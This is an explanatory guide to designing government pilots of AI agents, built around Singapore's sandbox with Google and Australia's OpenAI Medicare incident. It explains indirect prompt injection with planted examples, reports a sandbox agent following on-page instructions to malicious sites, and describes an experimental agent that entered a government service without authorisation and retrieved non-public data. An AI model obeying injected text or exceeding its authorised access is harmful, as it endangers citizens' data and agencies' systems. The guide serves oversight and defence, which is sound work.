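# How to design government pilots of AI agents with joint safety monitoring and staged evaluation

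## What a government pilot of AI agents is for

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking steps itself, such as opening pages, calling tools or filling in forms. A government pilot of AI agents is a time-limited trial in which a public body (a ministry, agency or council) gives an agent a small part of its work to find out whether to use it more widely and under what rules. The public body runs the trial and is accountable for it. The industry partner is a company that supplies the model or the agent and takes part in the trial.

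Many officials already use AI that only answers questions. By August 2025, about a third of Singapore's 150,000 public officers regularly used the government's chatbot, Pair, according to *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event* (2025). Agents are newer, and officials from several governments in a working group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development wrote in *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026) that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. A pilot helps in a modest way by giving a public body evidence from its own work before it commits to using agents.

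"Agentic AI" has no settled definition. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term for several co-ordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses it more broadly for any system that uses agents to plan and act over several steps.

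### One run of a computer-use agent

Some agents connect to other software through purpose-built interfaces, but a computer-use agent works through screenshots, clicks and typing, as a person would. That suits government, where much business still runs through web forms designed for people.

Suppose an officer asks such an agent to book an inspection for a café that has applied for a licence. The software around the model sends it the officer's request, a screenshot of the browser and a history of recent actions. The model proposes one action, such as clicking the button marked "Book an inspection". A separate program on the user's side carries out the click, then sends the model a new screenshot and the web address. The model proposes the next action, such as typing the licence number, and the loop repeats until the agent finishes the task, an error occurs, or a safety check or the user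 stops it. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) describes this loop. The full record of what the agent saw and did during a run, in order, is called its trajectory, and it is the basic evidence in any pilot.

Designers can put controls in this loop between the proposed action and its execution. In Google's version, a separate safety service assesses each proposed action before the program executes it, and for certain actions, such as a purchase, the model's reply includes a request for the user's confirmation. Pre-approval is a rule that a person must agree before the agent carries out an action. Post-hoc review means checking the action afterwards. It takes less effort and works well enough for a draft in a folder, but it comes too late to stop a message from reaching a citizen.

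The products change quickly. The October 2025 model worked mainly in web browsers. By June 2026, Google had built computer use for browsers, phones and desktop computers into its main Gemini Flash model, according to *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026). A public body that tests one version may therefore be offered another before it has finished writing up the results.

### Why an agent's mistakes are harder to contain

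If a chatbot gives the officer the wrong inspection date, she may notice before acting on it, but an agent that misreads the date books the appointment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) describes ordinary errors of this kind, in which the model misinterprets the user's goal or a page's content and then clicks the wrong button or fills in the wrong form, sometimes irreversibly. Chatbots also cause harm when people act on bad answers, but with an agent there may be no person between the error and the action. Teo, the Singaporean minister, called government a high-risk setting for this reason in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Preparing to Monitor the Impacts* (2026). She argued that a mistake about someone's health or benefits is bad enough when an official passes it on, and worse when the system also acts on it.

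The pages an agent reads can also change what it does. Whatever is on the screen enters the model as input alongside the officer's request, and the model does not reliably tell the two apart. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in a web page or uploaded document that the agent may take as an instruction. For example, an applicant's file might contain a line telling the agent to send the other files in the folder to an outside address. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a model trying to reach the user's goal may rely on unreliable instructions from the screen. A chatbot that reads web pages has the same weakness, but an agent logged in to a government system can do far more damage. This risk makes data minimisation important. It means using and disclosing only the personal data that the task needs, so the agent cannot leak files it was never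 given.

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a 20-step task without error in about 67 per cent of runs and a 50-step task in about 36 per cent. Real runs do not follow this formula. An agent may notice and correct a mistake, which improves the odds, or it may open the wrong applicant's record at step two and carry out every later step correctly on that record. Where several agents work in a chain, one agent's invented figure becomes the next one's input. IMDA gives the example of a false inventory number that leads other agents to order too much or too little stock. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025) likewise told Parliament that the risks of agents that send emails and update records "can have cascading consequences".

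Published scores are of limited help. Google's October 2025 model completed 69.0 per cent of the tasks on the official leaderboard of Online-Mind2Web, a standard test of web agents, but 65.7 per cent when the company Browserbase measured it. Those figures no longer represent the newest models. A larger problem is that a completion rate counts all failures alike. An agent fails the task whether it abandons a blank form or submits an incorrect one, but the difference matters a great deal to a benefits office.

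### Sandbox, pilot and full service

A sandbox is a closed test environment in which the agent's actions should have no effect on real people or records. IMDA distinguishes between tools that cannot affect any other system, tools that reach an organisation's internal databases, and tools that reach outside services. It also distinguishes permission to read data from permission to change it. Computer-use agents don't fit this scheme well because their main tool is a computer with a browser, and they can in principle do anything a person could do with it. To keep the sandbox closed, testers have to restrict what the browser can reach, for instance by giving the agent a copy of the website and invented applicants.

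A pilot may begin in a sandbox and then move to a limited number of real users. Mistakes then have consequences, but the public body still knows who the users are and can stop the pilot. For example, The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) reported in June that some public officers were testing AI Assistant Desk, a set of agent tools still in development, ahead of a wider roll-out planned for later in the year. Full service begins when the agent is open to everyone eligible, with no end date. Close supervision decreases at that scale, and IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical.

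Officials do not always use these words strictly. They may call a whole programme of joint work a "sandbox", and readers cannot tell from the name alone whether it involved real users or live records.

Staged evaluation means testing the agent again each time its reach grows, rather than only once at the start. The stages are separated by stage gates, which are decision points where the pilot widens, stays as it is, or stops, based on criteria the parties wrote in advance. Writing the criteria beforehand matters because by the time results arrive, people have usually spent money and made announcements. When the supplier changes the model or the public body changes the website, the testers run a regression test, which repeats an earlier set of tests to see whether anything has become worse. Pilots go in stages because nobody can foresee every risk, and IMDA recommends gradual roll-out with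 continuous monitoring for this reason. Its framework is now at version 1.5, with some additions from Rajah & Tann, the law firm that published *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*.

Joint monitoring means that the public body and the company both watch what the agent does and tell each other what they find. Neither can do it well alone. The company knows its model and safety filters, and may recognise an attack it has seen against another customer. But it can't tell that the licence number given for one café belongs to another. The officer handling the case can spot that in seconds, and she also receives any complaint.

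### The Singapore sandbox

The best documented case of such a partnership is the AI Agents Sandbox, which Google launched in August 2025 with three Singapore agencies: the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), IMDA, and the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds digital services for the rest of government. Teo announced it on 28 August at a Google Cloud event, promising the agencies early access to the computer-use tools of Project Mariner, Google's browser agent. GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI* reported that the parties were still exploring the idea at that point and planned to issue joint recommendations. The work took about four months and covered three uses: checking government websites, safety-testing chatbots, and helping people apply for social assistance. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026), the official summary of the joint white paper,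 which came out on 20 May 2026, says the purpose was to learn how computer-use agents operate in real-world settings and to use the lessons in developing, deploying and governing them.

### What the government wants to learn

A pilot should first test whether the agent is useful, since there is little point in making an agent safe for a job it cannot do. When she announced the sandbox, Teo described businesses that call one department after another to work out the order of licence approvals, and social workers who spend time on administrative requirements that they could spend on counselling. She later also cited Singapore's manpower shortage. A trial can check whether an agent meets these hopes, including whether it still saves officers time after someone has checked its work.

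A government also runs a pilot to see how agents fail, preferably where failures do little harm. Teo (2025) said in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at HLP (AI)* that agencies learn which guardrails they need by "observing how these systems behave – and sometimes fail". Safeguards written without such observation tend to require too many confirmations and miss the failures that actually happen.

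The remaining purpose of a pilot is to find out what rules to make. In August 2025, Teo raised the open questions of what permissions agents should have, when humans should be in the loop, and who should be accountable if things go wrong. MDDI (2025) told Parliament that October that existing law on matters such as personal data already covered many of the risks, and that it was running trials to understand what responsible use of agents takes in practice. The headline of CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) indicates that this work was still going on a year later. Accountability was also still being debated. "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," the junior minister Jasmin Lau told Parliament in November, as reported in AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

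Teo gave a further reason in February 2026, when she described the Google sandbox as a way to "try our own dog food", the software industry's phrase for using one's own product before selling it to others. She argued that the government would not have much credibility in governing agents if it did not do this.

First-hand use helps a government write rules for agents, but it is not a general requirement for regulating well. An official who has watched an agent fill in the wrong form will write a better rule about forms, and companies will find it harder to tell her that the rule is unworkable. But aviation regulators do not need to run airlines. In the same speech, Teo cited aviation and healthcare as fields that earned trust through assurance, and said that assurance for agents would require testing, standards and independent third parties. While those are immature, first-hand use makes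 up for some of what is missing. It cannot replace them, and a government learns mostly about the product it tried. Singapore also did not wait for the trial before giving guidance. IMDA published its framework in January 2026, four months before the sandbox report, and Teo said that the government could not wait for the consequences to show.

### What the company wants

Google says in *Accelerating AI impact in Singapore* that it wants to study how AI agents act outside the laboratory because their abilities are growing. Government work is well suited to this research because the forms are long, the rules are intricate, and officers are on hand who can tell whether the agent got the case right.

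Google also has a commercial interest in the sandbox. Techgoondu (2025), reporting from the event where Teo announced it, said Google was trying to win cloud customers across Southeast Asia. Google Cloud used the same event to present its new products as a launchpad for Asian companies. A government that has tried the technology is a valuable reference when selling to other customers. The white paper came out on the day that Google and MDDI announced a much wider National AI Partnership, covering health research, education and business. In MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026), the head of Google Singapore called that partnership "a scalable blueprint for responsible AI innovation, built in Singapore for the world".

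The company can still be a good partner. A supplier that hopes to sell agents to governments has good reason to find a dangerous failure in a sandbox before a customer finds it in service, and Teo has told companies that strong safety assurance will set them apart from competitors. The company's interests diverge from the public body's when results are disappointing or a stage gate requires a delay. The public body isn't neutral then either, because it has announced the project and may have a larger partnership to protect. Teo observed that claiming a system is safe is different from having someone else attest to it. The company that supplied the agent and the agencies that tried it wrote the sandbox white paper together.

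## Choosing the use cases

The tasks chosen for a pilot limit both the harm it can do and what anyone can learn from it. Public bodies have many tasks to choose from. GovInsider's *Clearing the air about agentic AI in government* lists suggestions for Singapore that range from answering routine questions to filing taxes and withdrawing pension savings through a chat window.

The choice of use case should start from a problem in the public body's own work. *How to scope and define human-centered agentic AI tools*, by Nava Labs, a team at an American government contractor, describes starting with the technology as a common mistake. Nava Labs built a form-filling agent with caseworkers in Riverside County, California, who had to ask clients for the same personal details several times because their computer systems did not share data. An agent might solve that problem, but so might connecting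 the systems. An ordinary script is more predictable than an agent when every case follows the same steps, and both Nava Labs and IMDA suggest considering a script for such work. Agents make more sense when forms and pages vary too much for a script.

### Six questions about a task

When choosing a use case, a public body needs to establish how much harm an error could do, and to whom. If a licensing officer's agent books a café inspection for the wrong day, an inspector wastes a morning. If the agent can also close applications that look incomplete, a similar mistake could keep a café shut for weeks. In benefits work, errors often harm someone other than the person using the agent. Nava Labs' *How to adapt agentic AI for caseworkers* points out that caseworkers are responsible for what the agent does, but their clients live with the consequences.

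It also matters whether someone can undo the error. Staff can rebook an inspection in a minute, but they can't unsend an email. Sometimes reversing a decision doesn't undo the harm. A benefits office can pay arrears after a wrongful refusal, but by then the family may have missed a rent payment.

One question in choosing a use case is what data and tools the task needs. An agent that checks whether a licence form is complete needs the form and the rules, but not the owner's tax records. Asking this early also shows whether the task is feasible. In Riverside County, the case management system could pass basic demographic data to the agent but not everything, and Nava Labs designed the prototype around what was available.

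The public body should then find out who can write the text that the agent reads, because attackers carry out indirect prompt injection by putting instructions in that text. An agent that reads only pages written by the public body's own staff is much harder to attack.

Testers need a correct answer to check the agent's work against. A licence number is right or wrong, but officers may disagree about whether a refusal letter is clear. A task that depends on judgement can still go into a pilot if experienced officers grade the results, ideally with two of them grading the same sample separately to see how often they agree. Their experience matters because wrong answers can look sensible to an outsider. Nava Labs' agent answered "No" to a question about homelessness after finding a mailing address on the client's file, and it took caseworkers to recognise that as a bad assumption.

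Finally, how much officer time does the task take today, how long do applicants wait, and how often do officers make mistakes? Suppose an officer spends 40 minutes on a form without an agent and 30 minutes with one, mostly on checking. Over 200 forms a month, that saves about 33 hours, which may or may not cover the cost of the agent. If 5 per cent of the agent's forms contain errors, that is an improvement where officers' current error rate is 8 per cent, but not where it is 2 per cent.

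### How IMDA assesses and bounds risk

In the first part of its framework, which covers many of the same points, IMDA tells organisations to weigh a use case's risks against its benefits. It says that risk depends on impact (how much harm a failure would do) and likelihood (how probable the failure is). Impact rises when few errors are acceptable in the field, when the agent can change records as well as read them, and when its actions are hard to reverse. Access to sensitive data also raises impact, especially if the agent keeps that data between sessions. Likelihood rises with the complexity of the task and the agent's freedom to choose its own steps. Access to external systems raises both, because an agent connected to them can leak data and take in malicious text.

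In May 2026 IMDA added the complexity of the whole system as a factor. It also added the use of agents that an outside company supplies or operates, because the organisation can see and control less of what they do. Every pilot with an industry partner carries that supplier risk, which is a reason to rate all the tasks a little more cautiously but doesn't help in choosing between them.

Once an organisation has chosen a use case, it limits the risk by restricting the agent. IMDA recommends giving the agent only the tools and data it needs, making it follow a set procedure where possible, and preparing a way to take it offline. It prefers limits that software enforces to instructions in a prompt. An agent told not to open the payments system might still open it unless it has no login. Some risk will remain, and the organisation has to decide whether to accept it.

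The framework's most concrete example here is Dayos, a Singapore company that uses an agent for internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

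Dayos rated individual actions rather than whole jobs, and public bodies can do the same. "Help with benefits" has no single level of risk because it includes explaining the rules, drafting a form and submitting it, and each action can have its own limits. The scores deserve some caution, though. Dayos counts a password reset as fully reversible. The reset itself is, but if the agent grants one to an impostor, they can read the mailbox before anyone notices.

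IMDA's lists also leave gaps for a public body to fill. They cover risk in detail but include no comparable factors for benefit, and they omit whether testers have a correct answer to check the agent's output against. They have no weights or thresholds, so two agencies could apply them to the same task and reach different conclusions.

### Internal and public-facing agents

*Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), from the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, divides agents more simply, with one practical guide for internal-facing agents and another for external-facing ones, such as a chatbot that helps residents apply for benefits. The playbook is for state and local agencies that build agents for non-experts. Teams that cannot follow all of it should concentrate on the parts that matter most for their agent's risks, and record what they left out and why.

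The division is quick to apply, and it matters because an agency can train its staff but not the general public, and some outsiders will try to trick the agent. IMDA describes how Stability Solutions, a software company, runs 26 agents with wide access to company information. When it built its first agent for outsiders, it limited that agent to a separate, curated set of data and had employees vet incoming messages before they reached the agent.

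But the agent's users are only one source of risk. A caseworker's agent is internal, yet it may read documents that outsiders upload, and its mistakes affect a client who never uses it. An agent that tells residents when the library opens is public-facing and nearly harmless. The Urban Institute's division is a good guide to what support users will need, but a public body needs something closer to IMDA's factors to judge how dangerous the task is.

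### Singapore's three tasks

Google and the Singapore agencies chose tasks at different levels of risk so that the sandbox would give what the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore calls "meaningful and well-rounded insights". In the website task, the agent looked for slow pages, faulty search functions and leftover test content. In the chatbot task, it entered test prompts to help check whether chatbots met the government's requirements before release. In the social assistance task, it guided applicants or social workers through a complex application. All three tasks used a computer-use agent, so comparing them helps show how much of the risk comes from the setting.

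The table below applies the six questions to these tasks. The ratings are the author's, not Google's or the agencies', and describe each task in ordinary use, before anyone adds limits.

| Question | Checking government websites | Safety-testing chatbots | Helping with social assistance applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is an error? | Low: a fault stays online, or an engineer chases a false alarm | Medium: an unsafe chatbot may pass and go live | High: a family in need may lose money or wait longer for it |
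| Can someone undo it? | Yes, by running the check again | Mostly, until officials release the chatbot | Until submission; nobody can recall leaked data |
| What data and tools does it need? | Low risk: public pages and a browser | Medium risk: harmful test prompts, and a model that will agree to enter them | High risk: income, identity and household details, and access to the form |
| Can outsiders write what it reads? | Sometimes, for example in advertisements | Yes: an outside chatbot can put anything in its replies | Sometimes, on web pages or in supporting documents |
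| Is there a correct answer? | Yes: testers can plant faults and count how many the agent finds | Partly: prompts are easy to check, but judging replies takes expertise | Partly: most fields have a right answer, but relevance takes judgement |
| What does it cost today? | Engineers' time, less what scripts already save | Manual testing, which grows with each chatbot and language | In-person help, helplines and chasing incomplete forms |

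Overall, websites are the safest use case and social assistance is the riskiest, but chatbot testing is the most exposed to outsiders' text because the agent has to read replies from someone else's system. The sandbox team therefore tested what happened when a malicious chatbot put instructions in its replies. An average score would hide this exposure, so it is better to base the limits on each use case's worst answers. This means the chatbot tester can open only approved addresses and the social assistance agent cannot submit a form.

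The ratings then change with the limits on what each agent can do. If the social assistance agent works on a copy of the form for invented applicants, an error harms nobody, though the agent is still open to prompt injection if it can reach the public web. The website agent does little harm if it only reads pages, but its rating can get worse if it tests a complaints form by submitting it, because someone then has to sort out the false complaints.

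The row on costs has the weakest evidence. The Cyber Security Agency's summary lists the work that agents might reduce but gives no figures for hours or money, so these ratings cannot show which task would save the most.

### Whether to include a risky task

On 1 May 2026 the American cyber-security agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and warned that agents bring unexpected behaviour and gaps in accountability. According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", in a passage quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes spook shops warn agentic AI too wonky*. Starting with low-risk tasks limits the harm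 from mistakes and lets staff learn to supervise an agent before much depends on it.

But the results may not carry over to other tasks. A benefits office would learn almost nothing from a year of web page checks about how an agent handles personal data, because the checks involve hardly any. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI agents sandbox reveals efficiency gains but also significant risks* reports that in the sandbox's social assistance task, the agent often entered personal details that the application did not require.

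Low-risk tasks may also be the ones people least want help with. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* describes a trial that added live chat with human staff to Wanda, a chatbot for a benefits programme in New York State. Applicants wanted confirmation, next steps and a resolution, but even the human staff often had to refer them elsewhere because the staff had no access to the underlying systems. That access would have made the service useful, but it also makes an agent risky.

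The alternative is to choose a risky task and restrict the agent's role. In Riverside County the agent drafts the application, but a caseworker must submit it. The agent may not decide whether anyone is eligible and may only raise doubts, for instance when a man over 70 appears to qualify for pregnancy-related support. The British government also went beyond back-office work when it chose jobseekers for its pilot.

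Close limits have drawbacks. If a caseworker checks every form, the pilot produces evidence about the agent and the caseworker together, but little about the agent alone. Frequent checks can also be unwelcome or ineffective. Riverside caseworkers told Nava Labs that they would not want a tool that gave them more redundant input and review, and people who face too many approval requests start to accept them by default.

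Including one risky task is still the better strategy for a government with the staff to supervise it, provided that the task starts in a sandbox with invented applicants. This fits the five countries' advice, because a trial that uses no real person's data and has no real effects is low-risk whatever its subject. The task conflicts with that advice only when real applicants join, and by then the public body has evidence to help it decide whether to go ahead. A small council that cannot spare officers to check every form should stay with low-risk tasks and read other governments' results.

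### Signs of a bad choice

A task chosen for publicity often has a launch date before anyone has described the problem. Its cases tend to be tidy ones that look good in public, and they leave out the difficult applicants who take up most of an office's time. It helps to ask the sponsors what result would make them drop the project, because sponsors who cannot think of one are planning a demonstration.

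A missing baseline is just as serious and much easier to overlook. Officers change how they work once they start using an agent, so nobody can reliably measure the old process afterwards. Timing cases and counting corrections for a few weeks beforehand is usually enough to start with. An office that cannot spare the effort to do this probably cannot supervise an agent either.

Trouble finding an owner for the agent is another bad sign. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, recommends that each agent have one accountable owner, who should come from the business side if the agent automates work with customers. If the department that does the work won't name an owner, it may have doubts about the task, and the project team should hear them.

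The team should also be able to write down what counts as a pass before it builds anything, as Nava Labs advises. If it cannot, the task is probably too vague. For example, testers can check whether an agent managed to "complete the household section without a wrong entry, and leave unknown answers blank", but "improve the applicant's experience" gives them no specific result to check.

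## Dividing duties between the public body and the company

Once a public body has chosen a task, it needs a written agreement with the company before anyone runs the agent. Ordinary software contracts cover price, support hours and liability. They rarely settle who may loosen a content filter, or whom the company should ring when an agent opens the wrong person's file on a Friday evening. The parties need answers to at least these questions:

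- Who can see the agent's logs, and what will the company disclose about the model?
- Who may change or loosen a safeguard?
- Who can stop the agent, and who can restart it?
- Who pays for fixes?
- Who reports an incident, to whom, and how fast?
- Who owns the findings, and who may publish them?
- How can the public body leave?

### Who is best placed to act

The Singapore sandbox produced a general rule for dividing safeguards. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, responsibility for securing an agent is shared, with safeguards at the level of the platform or model, the organisation that uses it, and the end user. Responsibility for each risk depends on who can best anticipate and manage it.

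For the agent that books café inspections, only the company can train the model to resist instructions hidden in a web page. The licensing office decides which sites the browser can open and what the agent's login allows, because the company doesn't know which of the office's records are sensitive. The officer confirms the booking because she knows which café she meant.

When a public body and a company share responsibility for a risk, each can easily assume that the other is handling it. Suppose an applicant uploads a floor plan containing hidden text that tells the agent to email the case file to an outside address. The company assumes that the office has blocked outgoing email, the office assumes that the company's safety service will catch the attack, and the officer clicks "yes" on yet another confirmation box. To prevent this, the parties can name a single owner for each risk and keep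 the other layers as backup.

Users should mainly check what they know better than anyone else, such as who lives in their household. The rule can also put too much responsibility on users, because they are often the last people able to stop an error. Someone applying for emergency assistance who has never seen an agent before and needs the money this week is unlikely to recognise a prompt injection.

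### Access to logs and model details

The public body should keep its own copy of every trajectory. If it runs the program that carries out the agent's clicks, it can record most of what happened without the company's help. But it cannot see which version of the model answered, or why the company's safety service blocked an action. The company should supply this information, and should also report model changes and any weaknesses it has found in its own tests.

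Companies can fairly withhold some details, because a full description of a safety filter would help people get around it. They can show such material to a few named officials in confidence.

The company will want logs too, to spot attacks and improve its product. Keeping them is harmless in a sandbox with invented applicants, but with real applicants, screenshots can capture identity numbers and financial details, as Fintech News Singapore notes in its account of the sandbox. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company has to receive the screenshots but doesn't have to keep them. A sensible default is for the company to delete real users' screenshots after a short fixed period, not train models on them, and ask the public body for a copy when it needs to investigate a particular failure.

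### Loosening a safeguard

Early in the Singapore sandbox, the chatbot tests stopped. Fintech News Singapore reports that the model's default content filters blocked some of the prompts the agent was supposed to enter, flagging them as unhelpful or potentially harmful. The filters were working as intended, since a model has little information for distinguishing a safety tester from someone who wants a harmful answer. But the agencies could not test a chatbot's defences without prompts like these.

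The agencies knew which prompts they needed, but the filters were part of Google's model. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore concludes that systems should be safe by default and allow some customisation, within bounds that keep experiments from creating new risks. That supports loosening a filter for a test, but the public body and the company still have to agree on who decides and what the bounds are.

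Google's *Agents Safety Filter Allowlist Form* shows one way to divide the decision between customer and supplier. Customers use it to ask Google to stop automatically filtering generated responses for selected safety attributes. The applicant must have authority to ask on the organisation's behalf, and must explain why it needs the exception, what the use is and who will see the output. Google can refuse, but if it approves, the change typically takes three to five business days. A week's wait is tolerable once in a four-month trial, but not every time a test fails, so testers should try a sample of their prompts before the start date and request all the exceptions together.

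In a joint pilot, either party should be able to tighten a safeguard alone, but loosening one should require approval from a named person on each side. Each approval should cover one agent in one test environment and expire on a set date. Otherwise, a setting loosened for a chatbot test in March may still be in place when the public starts using the agent in June.

It should also be narrow. An agent that tests chatbots needs permission to type harmful prompts, but not to open unknown websites or skip confirmations, and one general "testing mode" might switch off all these protections. Testers should record the settings with the results. The sandbox agent entered prompts with close to full accuracy, presumably after someone had changed either the filters or the prompts, so that figure is a poor guide to the product's performance with default settings.

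### Stopping, repairing and leaving

Either the public body or the company may be the first to learn of a danger, so each should be able to stop the agent immediately without the other's consent. Both should have to agree before it is restarted. The staff from both sides who monitor the agent daily should be able to stop it without calling a meeting.

The public body also needs to be able to stop the agent even when the company's support line is closed. Cancelling the agent's login to government systems is usually the simplest way. Staff should try this before launch and know what happens to work in progress, because an applicant may be left with a half-finished form and a deadline that evening. Someone has to be ready to finish those cases by hand. A company that wants to withdraw its product for commercial reasons should give several weeks' notice.

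Each party can pay for repairs to the layer it controls. The company fixes the model and its safety service, and the public body fixes its website and permissions. Responsibility is harder to assign in some cases. If the benefits office redesigns its form and the agent starts putting rent in the income box, the office caused the change, but the agent was brought in to cope with varied forms. A small joint budget for such cases costs less than arguing over who should pay.

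Correcting errors for the people affected also costs money. If the agent enters the wrong household size on 40 applications, and an officer needs 45 minutes to correct each one and phone the family, that is 30 hours of work. The public body should do this work immediately and settle the cost with the company later. A company that runs a pilot for free may not have committed to anything, so the agreement should set deadlines for it to fix serious faults, whether or not it is paid.

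The public body should be free to leave at any stage gate, with no penalty and no commitment to buy. It should be able to take its trajectories, instructions and test cases in a form that works with another supplier's agent. The test cases are probably the most valuable because they record what officers have learned about how the work goes wrong. A public body that expects to run the system itself after the pilot, as the British government does with its jobseeker pilot, also needs the code and training for its staff. In every case, some officers should keep doing the task without the agent, because otherwise the office may be unable to leave in practice.

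### Reporting an incident

An incident in Australia in 2026, though not part of a pilot, shows what can go wrong with notification. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. One experimental agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending when it got into a Medicare statistics service run by Services Australia and retrieved data that was not public, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

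The direct damage was small, but reporting was slow at every step. The table lists the delays that Information Age documents alongside the author's suggested terms for shortening them in a pilot.

| Step | Time it took | Term for a pilot agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the incident internally | Nearly eight weeks, from 19 June to 12 August at the latest | The company and the public body review the agent's logs every week |
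| OpenAI notifies Services Australia | At least four weeks, to 10 September | First notice within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion |
| Services Australia sees the email, sent to an inbox for tip-offs from the public | Almost 36 hours | A phone call to a named duty officer, who must acknowledge it |
| The Prime Minister's office and national cyber-security officials learn of it | Nine days after the email | The public body lists beforehand whom it will tell, and tells them the same day |

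OpenAI said it waited because it had meant to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The agency could have begun closing the weakness while the company was still investigating, though the instinct to wait is understandable, since early reports are often wrong and a company doesn't want to alarm a government over nothing. OpenAI later accepted that it should have notified the government promptly, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026).

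The deadline in a notification clause should run from when someone first suspects an incident, even if they don't yet understand it. The first notice can be a few lines on which system is involved, what the agent seems to have done, whether it is still running, and what is still unknown. If the agent may still be acting, this notice should come within minutes. A fuller account can follow within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The European Union's NIS2 directive on cyber-security sets out a similar sequence for significant incidents, so many companies already have staff who work to similar deadlines.

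The parties also have to define an incident. The definition should include near misses, such as an agent that tried to open another applicant's file and failed only because it had no permission. It should also include serious failures of the same model elsewhere, reported with other customers' names removed. A clause that covered only "the service" would miss a case like Australia's, where the agent was in internal evaluation. The public body has the same duty to report incidents to the company.

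The parties also need a rule for public statements. Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Each party can promise the other a day's warning, provided that neither can use this to delay telling a regulator or the people affected.

The government was partly at fault. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, criticises the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure. It also concludes that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks and not for novel events like this one. A company's prompt call to the right person can achieve little if that person doesn't know what to do next.

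A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so legislation has to cover the others, such as OpenAI, which had no pilot with Services Australia. In November 2026 the Australian government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cyber-security incidents or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Pilot agreements can already replace "rapidly" with a deadline in hours.

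### Can partners judge their own product?

Joint publication, as in Singapore, lets each side correct the other's mistakes, but both have to accept every sentence. The public body should keep the right to publish its own findings, including failures. It can give the company 30 days to point out factual errors and details that would help attackers, but should not let it veto publication.

Even then, the people who planned and announced a pilot also grade it. In *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (May 2026), the campaign group Privacy International argues more broadly that governments are bringing opaque AI systems into public services without enough openness about how they store and process people's data. It also argues that the United States, and increasingly Britain, are approaching AI as customers and business partners, where others had approached it as regulators. British officials told the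 group that their work with AI companies was "collaboration", not "procurement", because they intended to scale the tools up rather than use them off the shelf. The label could matter if it lets a project avoid the competition and disclosure that usually come with a public purchase.

These worries apply with some force to joint pilots, though the Singapore partners did publish unflattering findings. Fintech News Singapore reports that the social assistance agent sometimes visited potentially malicious websites after mistaking text on a page for instructions. A pure marketing exercise would have left that out. But the official summary gives no error rates, so readers cannot check a phrase like "not entirely error free."

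Outside testers are the obvious remedy, and Singapore has tried them. In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, and by May they had paired 17 organisations that deploy AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* describes the programme that followed, in which the testing firm runs the tests and participants publish their methods and difficulties in a set format.

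This shows that deployers can find and work with outside testers, but its terms would not satisfy a critic of joint pilots. The results stay confidential between the deployer and the tester. Participants can keep regulators out, and nobody certifies the application at the end. The tests cover the application, not the underlying model. IMDA also offers testing firms introductions to potential customers, and a firm that hopes for repeat work has a reason to be lenient. These terms make sense for persuading private companies to try testing, but a government pilot that spends public money and affects people's benefits should be more open.

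IMDA went further on 14 October 2026 by announcing an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms, AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports. It also announced a starter kit for testing agents, which covers the tools they use, the data they access and the decisions they make, according to Chee (2026) in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*. Accreditation should help a public body that can't judge a testing firm's competence. The head of the Australian Computer Society raised the same problem after Australia's government announced that the national AI Safety Institute would assess models independently, asking how anyone would know that the assessors were capable, Information Age reports.

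An accredited firm may be competent without being independent of the company whose product it tests, or of the government. IMDA was a partner in the agents sandbox, so a firm that wanted to stay on good terms with it might hesitate to criticise a pilot that IMDA had helped to run.

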